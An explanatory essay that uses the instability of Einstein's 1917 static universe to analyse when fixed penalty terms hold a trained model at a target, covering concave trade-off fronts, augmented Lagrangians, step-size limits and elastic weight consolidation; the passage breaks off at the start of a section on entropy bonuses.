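# Einstein's cosmological constant and the stability of corrective penalties in trained systems

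## What did Einstein add to his equations, and why did his static universe prove unstable?

The cosmological constant is a number that Albert Einstein added in 1917 to the equations of general relativity, his theory of gravity. He assumed the universe was static, neither growing nor shrinking, but his original equations had no static solution for a universe filled evenly with matter. The constant acts as a repulsion that, at the right value, exactly cancels gravity and allows a static universe. In 1930 the English astronomer Arthur Eddington showed that this balance was unstable, because the slightest change in the universe's size would grow.

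Developers of machine-learning systems often face a similar problem. Training pushes a model towards a high score on some task but also away from behaviour the developers want to keep, so they add a penalty that pushes back. A penalty of the right size cancels the push from training, but the model may not stay at that balance point. Einstein's universe is a good example of why, since the mathematics takes only a few lines.

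An equilibrium is a state in which all the pushes on a system cancel, so the system stays there if nothing disturbs it. A perturbation is a disturbance to either the system's state or the conditions that act on it. An equilibrium is stable if the system returns to it, or stays near it, after a small perturbation of its state. In the simplest cases, this happens because of a restoring force, which pushes the system back toward equilibrium and appears only when the system has left it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl has a restoring force, while a pencil balanced on its tip is also in equilibrium but has none. Einstein showed that his universe was in equilibrium but did not ask whether that equilibrium was stable.

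### The static universe of 1917

Einstein presented his static model to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on 8 February 1917. Most astronomers then thought the universe was little more than the Milky Way, whose stars move very slowly compared with light. Einstein called these small velocities the most important fact known from experience about the distribution of matter, and he built a model in which matter as a whole is at rest. O'Raifeartaigh, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2017), in *Einstein's 1917 Static Model of the Universe*, analyse his paper paragraph by paragraph and find this assumption reasonable for its time. They find no evidence that Einstein knew the American astronomer Vesto Slipher had already measured nebulae receding at hundreds of kilometres a second. Einstein's other assumption, that matter fills space uniformly on the largest scales, was bolder, because visible matter is plainly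 clumped.

Einstein also had to specify what happens at the edge of the universe. He wanted a body's inertia (its resistance to being pushed) to come entirely from the other masses in the universe, but after a year of trying he had found no conditions at infinity that gave this result. He therefore proposed a finite space with no boundary, the three-dimensional counterpart of the surface of a ball, with a radius of curvature R.

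This universe did not satisfy his own field equations. Those equations tie the curvature of space and time to the matter present, and in a later review Einstein set out what goes wrong for uniform matter at rest. They require 1/R² to be zero and, at the same time, 3/R² to equal κρ, where ρ is the average density of matter and κ is a fixed constant (8πG/c², with G Newton's constant of gravity and c the speed of light). Only an empty universe meets both demands. Einstein therefore added a term to the side of the equations that describes curvature, a new constant λ multiplied by the quantity that defines distances in space and time. The term respects the principles of relativity, and if λ is small enough it leaves the motions of the planets alone. The static universe now satisfies the equations on one condition:

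λ = κρ/2 = 1/R²

The constant λ thus fixes both the density and the size of the universe, so a universe with a given density can be static at only one value of λ. Einstein acknowledged that existing knowledge of gravitation did not justify the term, and wrote that it was necessary "only for the purpose of making possible a quasi-static distribution of matter".

He was less clear about what the term did. Earlier in the paper he had shown that Newton's law of gravity runs into trouble in an infinite universe, and had suggested a repair, as a foil for what was to come. The law relates the gravitational potential φ, whose slope gives the force on a body, to the density of matter. Einstein's repaired version was

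∇²φ − λφ = 4πGρ

where ∇²φ measures how the slope of φ changes from place to place. The extra piece weakens gravity over very long distances. Einstein then described his change to general relativity as perfectly analogous to this one, and he was wrong. As O'Raifeartaigh and colleagues explain, following several earlier analysts, when gravity is weak and motion slow the new term reduces to something else:

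∇²φ + c²λ = 4πGρ

Here λ represents a constant repulsion that is the same everywhere and independent of the matter, instead of multiplying the potential. The slip matters for stability, even though relativity allows the term under either description. Under the first equation, uniform matter of any density produces a constant potential, which exerts no force, so matter stays at rest even if its density doubles everywhere. Under the second, the forces cancel at only one density, ρ = c²λ/4πG, which is Einstein's condition again. Someone thinking of the first equation would have had little reason to worry about the effect of a uniform change in density.

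Einstein never examined whether his static universe was stable. O'Raifeartaigh and colleagues call this perhaps the strangest aspect of the paper, because the density ρ is only an average over a universe whose contents move about, while λ is a constant. The theologian Richard Bentley had raised the same worry with Isaac Newton, who supposed that in an infinite universe the pulls on each star cancel. Bentley observed that such a balance would be unstable, and Newton had no good answer. *Einstein's cosmic model of 1931 revisited* (O'Raifeartaigh and McCann, 2013) suggests that Einstein missed the instability because he assumed from the start that the radius of the universe does not change. He therefore never wrote down the equations for how the radius changes with time, in which the instability is easy to see.

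### What a small disturbance does

Suppose that the radius can change, and call it a. Take matter without pressure, which cosmologists call dust, and choose units in which the speed of light is 1. General relativity then gives

3ä/a = Λ − 4πGρ

where ä is the acceleration of the radius and Λ is the modern symbol for Einstein's λ. The right-hand side is a contest between repulsion and gravity. If the amount of matter stays the same, its density falls as the volume grows, so ρ is proportional to 1/a³. In the static universe, with radius a₀ and density ρ₀, the acceleration is zero and therefore Λ = 4πGρ₀.

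Now displace the radius by a small fraction δ, so that a = a₀(1 + δ). The density becomes ρ₀/(1 + δ)³, which for small δ is close to ρ₀(1 − 3δ). Gravity's share of the right-hand side drops from Λ to Λ(1 − 3δ), and what remains is 3Λδ. The left-hand side is close to 3δ̈. Dividing by three,

δ̈ = Λδ

The acceleration has the same sign as the displacement, so the displacement grows faster and faster. For a marble in a bowl, the two have opposite signs, and the marble rolls back.

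If the universe expands by one per cent in every direction, the same matter occupies about three per cent more volume, so its density and gravitational pull fall by about three per cent. The repulsion stays the same because Λ is a constant, so it is now stronger than gravity. The universe expands further, gravity weakens again, and the expansion never stops. If the universe instead contracts by one per cent, gravity becomes stronger than the repulsion, and the contraction continues until everything collapses. Einstein chose the value of Λ that balances gravity at one density, and nothing in his model adjusts it when the density changes.

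The equation also gives the speed of the runaway. Its solutions combine a part that grows as e^(√Λ t) with a part that shrinks as e^(−√Λ t). A universe displaced outwards would follow the shrinking part alone only if it were moving inwards at exactly the right speed. With any other initial velocity, the solution includes some of the growing part, which soon dominates. Since Λ = 1/R², the growing part increases by a factor of e (about 2.7) in a time R/c, which is how long light takes to travel a distance R.

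Einstein estimated R but left the estimate out of the paper. In letters of February and March 1917, quoted by O'Raifeartaigh and colleagues, he took a density of 10⁻²² grams per cubic centimetre from star counts and calculated a radius of about 10⁷ light-years. This bothered him, because astronomers could see only about 10⁴ light-years. His radius is an order-of-magnitude estimate. The formula gives closer to 3.5 million light-years for that density, which would shorten the times below by a factor of about three. With Einstein's figure, the growth time is about 10 million years.

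If such a universe starts at rest with its radius off by a tenth of one per cent, the displacement grows as δ₀ cosh(t/τ), where δ₀ is the starting value and τ the growth time. It becomes as large as the radius after about 76 million years. This is a rough estimate, since the approximation assumes small displacements and breaks down towards the end, but the order of magnitude is right. Reducing the initial error to one part in a million extends the time to about 145 million years, and each further thousandfold reduction adds only another 69 million. Around 1931 astronomers believed many stars were more than 10¹² years old. For Einstein's universe to have outlived such stars, its initial displacement would have had to be smaller than about one part in 10 to the power 43,000.

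### How the instability came to light

In 1922 the Russian physicist Alexander Friedman published equations for a universe whose radius changes, derived from Einstein's theory with λ included. Einstein first replied that Friedman had made a mistake. He withdrew the criticism a year later, but in a surviving draft of the withdrawal he remarked that one could hardly ascribe a physical significance to the result.

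Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist who did not know of Friedman's work, derived similar equations in 1927 and connected them with the receding nebulae. *Editorial note to "A Homogeneous Universe of Constant Mass and Increasing Radius"* (Luminet, 2013) provides a full translation of Lemaître's paper. Lemaître gave λ the same value as Einstein had and found a universe that is indistinguishable from Einstein's in the infinite past and then expands forever. In his table, the radius grows from twice to twenty times its original value in 4.31 units of time, where one unit is the time light takes to cross the original radius R₀. His formula also confirms the calculation above, because close to R₀ it reduces to a displacement that grows as e^(t/R₀), the growing solution of δ̈ = Λδ. Lemaître's solution thus described how a universe moves away from Einstein's static state, but he did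 not explicitly say that Einstein's model was unstable. When he discussed the paper with Einstein at a conference in Brussels that autumn, Einstein praised the technique and called the physics "abominable".

Eddington had received a copy of Lemaître's paper in 1927 but had either not read it or not seen its importance. Early in 1930, he and a colleague, George McVittie, were working out whether Einstein's universe was stable when Lemaître wrote to remind him of the paper. Eddington saw at once that Lemaître's formulae contained the answer, and in May he published "On the instability of Einstein's spherical world". His argument needed hardly any algebra. Expansion and contraction balance only while the density equals the value set by λ. If the density falls slightly below that value, the universe begins to expand, which lowers the density further. Likewise, a slightly higher density starts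 a contraction that raises the density further.

Einstein stayed with Eddington in Cambridge that June. Nobody recorded what they said about cosmology, but within a year Einstein had given up the static universe. Nussbaumer (2013), in *Einstein's conversion from his static to an expanding universe*, argues that the model's instability influenced him more than the American astronomer Edwin Hubble's evidence that distant nebulae recede faster the further away they are. In the popular story, Hubble converted Einstein by showing him this evidence in California early in 1931, but Einstein's travel diary for those months does not mention Hubble. In the paper he submitted in April 1931, Einstein states that a solution slightly different from the static one moves further from it over time, and that for this reason alone, regardless of Hubble's observations, he no longer ascribed physical meaning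 to his old model.

That evidence is strong but not quite decisive. A newspaper report from February 1931 quotes Einstein as saying that the redshifts of the nebulae had "smashed my old construction like a hammer blow", and he also wrote in the April paper that Hubble's results had removed the justification for assuming a static universe. He seems to have had both reasons and to have thought the instability sufficient by itself. He was also reluctant to give up the idea of an unchanging universe. Nussbaumer (2014), in *Einstein's aborted attempt at a dynamic steady-state universe*, describes an unpublished draft, which he dates to January 1931, in which space expands while new particles appear out of the vacuum to replace those that leave any given volume. The λ term served as the reservoir of energy. Einstein then found a numerical error, and correcting it made the model fail.

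In April he dropped λ. He had never liked it (in 1919 he had called it "gravely detrimental to the formal beauty of the theory"), and an expanding universe did not need it. The physicist George Gamow later reported that Einstein called the constant his biggest blunder, though some historians doubt this. Scientific American's *Einstein's Greatest Blunder?* (2017) suggests that, if he did say it, he probably meant his failure to notice that the constant did not make a static universe stable.

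O'Raifeartaigh and McCann locate Einstein's mistake of 1917 in the particular value he chose for λ, which had no real justification, rather than in the term itself. Richard Tolman, a Californian physicist, wrote to Einstein in 1931 that setting λ to zero without measuring it seemed arbitrary. At the end of the century astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and many cosmologists now attribute this to a nonzero cosmological constant. A constant repulsion may well exist, but it cannot hold a universe of dust at a fixed size.

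### Stable against what?

The calculation above allows only one kind of matter and one kind of disturbance, in which the whole universe swells or shrinks evenly, and the answer can change with other choices. In 1967 the physicist Edward Harrison showed that if radiation fills Einstein's universe instead of dust, uneven disturbances, with slightly more density in some places than in others, oscillate rather than grow. Gary Gibbons later extended the result to a wider range of fluids for one type of disturbance, and Barrow, Ellis and colleagues (2003), in *On the Stability of the Einstein Static Universe*, extended it to density disturbances in general. They found that no physically possible lump in the density will grow if c_s² is greater than 1/5, where c_s is the speed of sound in the fluid as a fraction of the speed of light. Radiation meets this condition, with c_s² = 1/3.

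The reason is that pressure competes with gravity. Pressure waves can cross a small clump and push it apart before gravity pulls it together, but a large enough clump collapses. Infinite flat space always has room for a clump that large. Einstein's space is finite, which limits the wavelengths that fit into it, and the longest wavelength that represents a real disturbance is half the circumference. In radiation, gravity overcomes pressure only at wavelengths above 61 per cent of the circumference, so no real disturbance is long enough to collapse. Dust has no pressure and its speed of sound is zero, so every clump grows, at the same rate as the uniform swelling that δ describes.

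This stability is limited. The lumps keep oscillating without dying away, so the universe stays near its equilibrium but never settles into it. The even expansion or contraction that Eddington considered is still unstable, whatever the speed of sound. Pressure makes that runaway faster for a given density, because in general relativity pressure adds to the pull of gravity. Barrow and colleagues also report an instability to disturbances that stretch space in some directions and squeeze it in others, in the same way at every point. The same equilibrium can therefore be stable against lumps and unstable against a change in overall size. A claim of stability is incomplete unless it specifies the disturbances, and a system can pass a test that covers only some of them and still fail under others.

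It is also unclear how much an instability proves. McCoy, in *Stability in Cosmology, from Einstein to Inflation*, points out that an unstable system in a laboratory does not last because its surroundings keep disturbing it, but the universe has no surroundings. Eddington accepted that the disturbance had to arise without "supernatural interference", and proposed that it came from diffuse matter gathering into galaxies. But gathering matter into clumps changes neither the total amount of matter nor the volume of space. Turning matter into radiation would raise the pressure and cause contraction, whereas the nebulae were moving apart. Nobody at the time found a convincing trigger for the expansion.

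McCoy goes further and denies that instability by itself refutes a model. If the static universe had matched the observations well, it could have served as a good approximation, and rejecting it only because it was unstable would show what he calls "a dubious insistence on stability". Eddington and Lemaître had drawn the opposite lesson from Einstein's. They found the instability useful because they kept the static universe as the starting point of the expansion.

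I think McCoy's logic is right, but the instability grows too fast for this to help the static model much. An unstable state can fairly describe a system for periods much shorter than its growth time. Here the growth time is ten million years, far less than the ages astronomers gave the stars, and the real universe, with its stars and empty spaces, was never perfectly uniform. The instability counts against the static model only in combination with these facts, and it would have mattered little if its growth time had been 10¹⁵ years.

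### The counterpart in machine learning

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has billions of them or more. Training changes the parameters little by little until the model does what its developers want. This requires a measure of how badly the model is doing, called a loss. In its first phase of training, a language model predicts the next word in many texts, and the loss is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. The task loss is the quantity that training would minimise if nobody added a penalty.

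The usual method of minimising it is gradient descent. At each step a computer works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much. These slopes together make up the gradient. The computer then moves every parameter a short distance in the downhill direction:

new parameters = old parameters − (step size × gradient)

and repeats this many thousands of times. The gradient plays the part of a force here. Where it is zero the parameters stop moving, and the model is in equilibrium.

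Later phases of training often use reinforcement learning, which works from scores and does not need correct answers to copy. The model produces an output, and some procedure, perhaps a second model that imitates human raters, gives that output a number called the reward. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more probable. It does this by adjusting the policy, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs. The task loss here is the negative of the average reward.

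Suppose that developers reward a chatbot for answers that raters like. Some stock phrasing scores a little better than the alternatives, so training makes it more probable, and after a while the chatbot phrases everything in the same way. The developers would like to keep some variety. They choose a way to measure variety, decide how much of it they want, and add to the task loss an expression that is large when variety is low:

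objective = task loss + β × penalty

The added expression is called the penalty term. Its weight relative to the task loss is set by the penalty coefficient, β. The target is the level of variety at which the developers mean to hold the model. Gradient descent now minimizes the sum of the task loss and the weighted penalty. With a suitable β, the slopes of the two are equal and opposite at the target, so gradient descent does not move the parameters from there.

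This is the position Einstein had reached in 1917. The task loss corresponds to gravity, the penalty corresponds to the repulsion, and β has the value that makes them cancel. Whether the target is stable depends on how each slope changes when the model drifts a little to one side (mathematically, on the curvature of the objective there), which the cancellation does not determine. If the pull of the task weakens as variety rises while the penalty keeps pushing just as hard, the model will drift towards ever more variety, much as Einstein's universe expands.

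The parallel is inexact because the universe has inertia. A net force changes its speed, which is why the stable disturbances of Harrison and Gibbons oscillate forever. Plain gradient descent with small steps has no inertia, because the parameters move a distance proportional to the current slope. A model near a stable target slides back towards it, while near an unstable one even a small error grows exponentially, as it does in cosmology. Training also removes the puzzle of where the first disturbance could come from, because it usually estimates each gradient from a small random sample of data, which disturbs the parameters at every step.

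Developers also have more freedom than Einstein did. As Tolman observed in the letter that Nussbaumer quotes, the λ term gave the field equations their most general form within the mathematical limits that physicists accepted, so only the constant's value was left to choose. Developers can set a penalty's coefficient, change it during training, or replace the penalty with one of a different shape.

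## When does a fixed penalty make the target a stable state?

A fixed penalty makes its target a stable equilibrium only if, at the target, the penalty cancels the push from training and the objective curves upwards. These are separate conditions, and the penalty's fixed coefficient is the only number that can be chosen to meet both.

Write f for the task loss, g for the quantity that the penalty measures, and c for the penalty coefficient (β in the previous section). For a model with a single parameter x, training minimises

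F(x) = f(x) + c·g(x)

and gradient descent with small steps moves x at the rate −F′(x), where the prime denotes a slope. Suppose the developers want x to rest at a target x\*. The slope must be zero there:

f′(x\*) + c·g′(x\*) = 0, so c = −f′(x\*)/g′(x\*)

This equation determines c. Now displace x from the target by a small amount u. Close to x\*, the slope of F is approximately its curvature multiplied by u, so

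u̇ = −F″(x\*)·u, where F″(x\*) = f″(x\*) + c·g″(x\*)

The displacement shrinks if the curvature F″(x\*) is positive and grows exponentially if it is negative. The developers cannot adjust the curvature separately, because the value of c that cancels the slopes also fixes it. The target's stability therefore depends on the shapes of f and g, which the developers may never have examined.

Einstein's error has this form. In his universe, gravity contributes a potential energy proportional to −1/a, where a is the radius, and the cosmological constant contributes one proportional to −Λa². When Λ is positive, both curve downwards at every radius, so their sum does too. Any positive Λ that balances a universe of dust therefore balances it at a maximum of the potential energy, where the equilibrium is unstable.

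### A target at the top of a hill

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example that can be solved by hand. The problem is to minimise the task loss, cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a level ε. Increasing x lowers cos x but raises sin x. Training on the task loss therefore pushes x upwards, and the best permitted point is the largest x within the limit, where sin x = ε.

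Take ε = 0.6. The target is then x = 0.6435, where cos x = 0.8. The slope of cos x there is −0.6 and the slope of sin x is 0.8, so a coefficient of 0.75 makes them cancel. The curvature at that point is

−cos x − 0.75 sin x = −0.8 − 0.45 = −1.25

and a displacement grows as e^(1.25t), where t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. A displacement of 0.001 becomes 0.1 in about 3.7 time units, or some 370 steps of size 0.01. After about 5.5 units x reaches π/2, where sin x is 1 and far over the limit. An equal displacement in the other direction takes x to 0 in about 5.2 units. The limit is then satisfied with plenty to spare, but the task loss is as high as it can be.

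A trigonometric identity shows what has gone wrong:

cos x + 0.75 sin x = 1.25 cos(x − 0.6435)

The penalised objective is a single cosine wave with its maximum exactly at the target. Changing the coefficient moves the maximum but does not turn it into a minimum.

Ramirez and colleagues prove that, for any ε between 0 and 1, no fixed coefficient recovers the target. The objective, cos x + c sin x, has a negative second derivative throughout the interval, so its minimum must be at one of the ends. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, so the minimum is at π/2 if c is below 1, at 0 if c is above 1, and at both if c is exactly 1.

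That result concerns the lowest point, which gradient descent does not always find. For any positive c, x can settle at either end of the interval. Starting points below the crest lead to 0, and those above it lead to π/2. With c = 0.75, the lower 41 per cent of the interval leads to 0. Raising c moves the crest but does not create a stable point between the ends.

### Concave trade-offs

The example comes from two 2021 essays that explain the failure graphically. In *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, Degrave and Korshunova (2021) plot the task loss against the penalty for the models that training could reach. The useful part of this plot is the Pareto front, the set of models for which neither quantity can be reduced without increasing the other. In the cosine example, the front is a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bulges away from the origin.

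All points with the same value of f + c·g lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum slides this line towards the origin until it just touches the front. If the front is convex (sagging towards the origin), the line touches it somewhere in the middle, and changing c tilts the line and moves the point of contact smoothly. If the front is concave, as the quarter circle is, the last contact is at one of the ends, whatever the value of c.

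This picture agrees with the curvature test. Let φ(g) be the task loss as a function of the penalty along the front. Then, for a model with one parameter,

F″(x\*) = φ″(g)·g′(x\*)²

so the target is unstable exactly where the front is concave. In the example φ″ is −1.95 and g′² is 0.64, and their product is the −1.25 found above.

In a model with many parameters, the target on a concave stretch is usually a saddle point. The target has the lowest task loss among models with the same value of g, so the objective curves upwards in every direction that leaves g unchanged. It curves downwards only in a direction that changes g, so the target can be unstable even when the curvature is positive in nearly every direction.

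Degrave and Korshunova turned a convex front into a concave one by changing only how the model's parameters determine its outputs, while keeping the losses and the training method the same. They expect most real fronts to have concave stretches between convex ones. On such fronts, a slight change in c can make the result jump from one convex stretch to another. In *How we can make machine learning algorithms tunable* (2021), they also calculated the correct coefficient in advance and held it fixed. On the concave front, some runs still ended far over the limit. The curvature test predicts this, because an accurate coefficient puts the equilibrium in the right place but does not make it stable.

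### When a fixed coefficient is enough

In some problems, a fixed penalty does make the target stable. Suppose the task loss is (x − 2)², the penalty is x², and the limit on the penalty is 1. At the target, x = 1, the slopes of the loss and the penalty are −2 and 2, so they cancel when the penalty's coefficient c is 1. The total curvature is then 2 + 2 = 4, which is positive, so the target is stable.

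Ramirez and colleagues prove the general version. If the task loss and the penalty are both convex functions of the parameters, there is a coefficient at which the best permitted model also minimises the weighted sum, provided the usual conditions for a Lagrange multiplier hold. That model is the only minimiser if the task loss is strictly convex. This works because neither function has negative curvature anywhere, so their sum with a positive coefficient has none either.

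Deep networks rarely meet this condition. As Degrave and Korshunova point out, a loss that is convex in a network's outputs need not be convex in its parameters. But positive curvature at the target is enough for the model to recover from small perturbations, and a network's loss can have that while being far from convex elsewhere.

Even when the target is stable, developers have to find the right coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted at most half of its weights to remain active, so they penalised the share of active weights. They ran training once with a coefficient that was too small and once with one that was too large, then repeatedly halved the interval on a logarithmic scale by testing its midpoint.

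| Training run | Penalty coefficient | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Finding a coefficient that came within one percentage point of the target took seven complete training runs. The experiment repeats one in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues, 2022), which needed at least six. The number of runs measures how much training the search requires. It is not evidence of instability, because the share of active weights falls steadily as the coefficient rises and training can reach the levels in between. Ramirez and colleagues also say that too strong a penalty hurts performance, but this experiment barely shows that effect. Training accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent in all seven runs, including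 the one that kept only a quarter of the weights.

Larger networks behave more like the cosine example. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues trained an image-recognition network called ResNet18, more than 80 per cent of its gates (switches that turn groups of weights on or off) stayed active while the coefficient rose through several orders of magnitude. The share then dropped suddenly to below 40 per cent. They also quote an earlier study by Gale and colleagues, who ran hundreds of experiments on a bigger network and got either full accuracy with no weights removed or a sparse network that did little better than guessing.

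A concave front would produce such all-or-nothing results, but other faults can too. Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw a similar failure in a related network and traced it largely to the gates, whose step size was too small for them to move. When they raised that step size from 0.1 to 6, even the fixed penalty could produce sparse and accurate networks. The sudden drop in ResNet18 remained after this correction, but it could reflect either a concave stretch of the front or a convex stretch where a small change in the coefficient has a large effect.

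A test by Ramirez and colleagues illustrates the second possibility. They required a simple classifier to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 fixed coefficients from 0 to 100. A coefficient of 1 gave 54 per cent, and the next one, 2.15, gave 75 per cent and cut accuracy from 99.5 to 74 per cent, so none of the 20 gave exactly 70 per cent. A multiplier, which changes during training, settled at 1.83 and gave 70 per cent with an accuracy of 84 per cent. A fixed coefficient of 1.83 would probably have worked too, and the researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable value.

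The paper limits its argument to requirements that developers are unwilling to trade against performance. It concedes that penalties suit quantities developers merely want to discourage, and that moderate tuning often gives adequate results. It also concedes that methods that enforce a constraint directly can oscillate or diverge, and that under either approach a model that meets a requirement on its training data may break it on new data. The paper also exempts classical penalty methods, which penalise the violation of a limit instead of the quantity itself.

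### A penalty with a restoring force

That exemption matters because the two kinds of penalty have different effects near the target. The slope of 0.75 sin x does not depend on ε, so the penalty pushes in the same way whether the limit is 0.6 or 0.3. A quadratic penalty includes the limit:

(k/2)(sin x − 0.6)²

Here k is the penalty coefficient. This penalty exerts no force at the target and pushes back towards it from either side, so it acts as a restoring force. It adds k·g′², or 0.64k, to the curvature at the target.

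Used alone, it holds x above the target. At the target, the task loss still pushes x upwards and nothing opposes it, so x rises until an equal push in the other direction balances it. With k = 10, this happens at sin x ≈ 0.697. The curvature there is about 3.7, so the equilibrium is stable, but it is well over the limit. Increasing k reduces the error roughly in proportion (k = 100 gives sin x ≈ 0.608) but never removes it.

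Combining the two penalties solves both problems. The linear term cancels the push from the task loss, and the quadratic term supplies the curvature:

cos x + 0.75 sin x + (k/2)(sin x − 0.6)²

The equilibrium is now exactly at sin x = 0.6, and its curvature is −1.25 + 0.64k, which is positive once k exceeds about 1.95.

| Penalty added to cos x | Equilibrium | Curvature there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
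| Linear, coefficient 0.75 | sin x = 0.6 | −1.25 | On target, unstable |
| Quadratic, k = 10 | sin x ≈ 0.697 | about 3.7 | Off target, stable |
| Both | sin x = 0.6 | 5.15 | On target, stable |

This combination is called an augmented Lagrangian. Ramirez and colleagues cite a textbook theorem showing that it works far beyond this example. Under standard regularity conditions, if the linear coefficient is correct, a large enough k makes the best permitted point a strict local minimum.

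The restoring force limits how far a wrong coefficient moves the equilibrium. With k = 10, using 0.65 instead of 0.75 moves it only from 0.6 to about 0.612. The linear penalty alone has no stable equilibrium between the ends with either coefficient.

The curvature test, however, covers only small perturbations, and sometimes only very small ones. With k = 2, just above the threshold, the target is stable, but x still moves to π/2 if sin x starts above 0.617. With k = 10, this happens only if sin x starts above about 0.976. A developer who wants the model to recover from larger disturbances therefore needs a k well above the minimum.

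### When the penalty is too strong for the step size

There is also an upper limit on k, because a computer takes steps of finite size. Let η be the step size and h the curvature at the target. One step of gradient descent changes a small displacement u to

new u = (1 − ηh)·u

If ηh is below 1, the model approaches the target from one side. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots, but lands closer than it started. Above 2 every overshoot is larger than the last. The full condition for stability is therefore

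0 < h < 2/η

For the combined penalty with a step size of 0.1, k must therefore lie between about 1.95 and 33. A step size of 0.01 raises the upper limit to about 314. The quadratic penalty alone works less well because it needs a large k to be accurate. Bringing sin x within 0.001 of the target takes a k of about 750, which gives a curvature of roughly 480 and requires a step size below about 0.004. Such small steps slow learning in every other direction. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) finds the same tradeoff in penalties that adjust themselves, where changing one setting to let training reach a wider range of solutions also increases numerical difficulty.

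Training can continue without diverging when the curvature exceeds 2/η. In deep networks, the largest curvature hovers around this value for much of training, a regime called the edge of stability. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, analyses how training avoids divergence. When the curvature rises above the limit, the parameters begin to oscillate across a steep valley in the loss. The oscillations push them along the valley towards where its walls are less steep, which lowers the curvature.

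This rescue depends on the curvature varying from place to place. A quadratic penalty on the parameters themselves has the same curvature everywhere, so there is no region where the curvature is lower.

Elastic weight consolidation uses a penalty of this kind. Researchers at DeepMind introduced it in 2017 to stop a network from forgetting an old task while it learns a new one. It adds to the new task's loss the term

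(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

where θᵢ is a parameter, θᵢ\* is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. The curvature of the penalty for each parameter is λFᵢ. Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, observe that the correction overshoots θᵢ\* whenever ηλFᵢ is greater than 1. A common version of the method adds up the Fᵢ from successive tasks, so the values can only grow, and they warn that training may diverge if λ is large.

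Maltoni and Lomonaco trained networks to recognise 50 objects that arrived in nine batches. With elastic weight consolidation and two related methods in their original form, the networks either did not learn consistently across the batches or forgot too much. They then modified elastic weight consolidation by averaging the Fᵢ over the batches, capping them at 0.001, and keeping λ below 1/(η × cap). This limit is half the value at which training on the penalty alone would diverge, which leaves some room for the curvature of the new task's loss.

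Kutalev and Lapina (2022), in *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues*, report "gradient explosion" when some of the importance values become extremely large. Their remedy puts the step size into the penalty, replacing each Fᵢ with

Fᵢ/(ηλFᵢ + 1)

The curvature is then λFᵢ/(ηλFᵢ + 1), which stays below 1/η however large Fᵢ becomes, so the penalty can no longer push a parameter past its old value in a single step.

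The same penalty can be too weak for other parameters. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that the usual way of calculating Fᵢ gives very little weight to examples the model already handles well. An example's weight depends on the square of the model's error, so, other things being equal, an answer given with 99 per cent confidence counts about 1/2,500 as much as one given with 50 per cent confidence. Later training can still destroy the more confident answer. Removing this imbalance raised accuracy on one image benchmark by 2.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1).

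A single λ thus multiplies curvatures of very different sizes. Raising it to protect the weakly held parameters may push the strongly held ones over the limit. It can also stop the network from learning. *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026) studied networks that recognise hand gestures from muscle signals, and found that a coefficient tuned on six people did not carry over to 27. When the coefficient was too large, the network froze and scored well only because its weights had hardly moved. The frozen network was stable but did not learn the new users' gestures, which it was also meant to do. Settings that avoided freezing still lost between 16 and 29 percentage points of accuracy through forgetting.

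### Friction

The universe has inertia and plain gradient descent does not, so the same curvature leads to different motion. With a curvature of −1.25, a displacement grows a hundredfold in 3.7 time units under gradient descent and in 4.7 time units in a system with inertia that starts at rest.

The difference matters more when the curvature is positive. No term in the equation for the radius depends on how fast the radius is changing, so there is no friction and an oscillation would never die away. Gradient descent settles because it lowers the objective whenever the slope is not zero (at the rate F′² when the steps are small), so it cannot climb back and repeat the motion. Many training methods add momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Discarding the rest acts as friction, so with suitable settings these methods settle too.

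The curvature test gives no answer when the curvature is zero. *From Combinatorics to Geometry* (2023) states the general rule for systems that continuously descend the slope of an objective. If the objective is analytic (equal to its own power series near each point), an equilibrium is stable exactly when it is a local minimum. However, a system disturbed from a stable equilibrium need not return to the same point. *Stability of Equilibria in Modified-Gradient Systems* (2016) constructs an example that amounts to a minimum surrounded by ever smaller rings on which the slope is zero. A system that starts between two rings stays near the minimum but can never reach it. This matters for large networks, where many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. A perturbed network may return to the target behaviour with different parameters, which is enough if the penalty was meant to hold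 only the behaviour.

When Einstein's universe leaves its equilibrium, it either expands without end or collapses. A training run that leaves an unstable target can instead settle at another equilibrium. In the cosine example, x comes to rest at 0 or π/2. The objective falls smoothly from 1.25 to 1 or 0.75 and then levels off, just as it would in a successful run. Degrave and Korshunova note that developers usually look only at this total and rarely plot the two losses separately. Those developers would see a run that had converged and might conclude that the coefficient needed a little more tuning.

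## Why does a constant entropy bonus often fail to hold a language model's randomness at a set level?

A constant entropy bonus often fails because the entropy at which it balances the reward depends on the data, the model and the stage of training. Even a stable balance can move far enough to ruin a training run. Long answers may also make some levels of entropy unstable, although the published experiments do not settle this.

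A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token a in its vocabulary a probability π(a), and the entropy at that position is

H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

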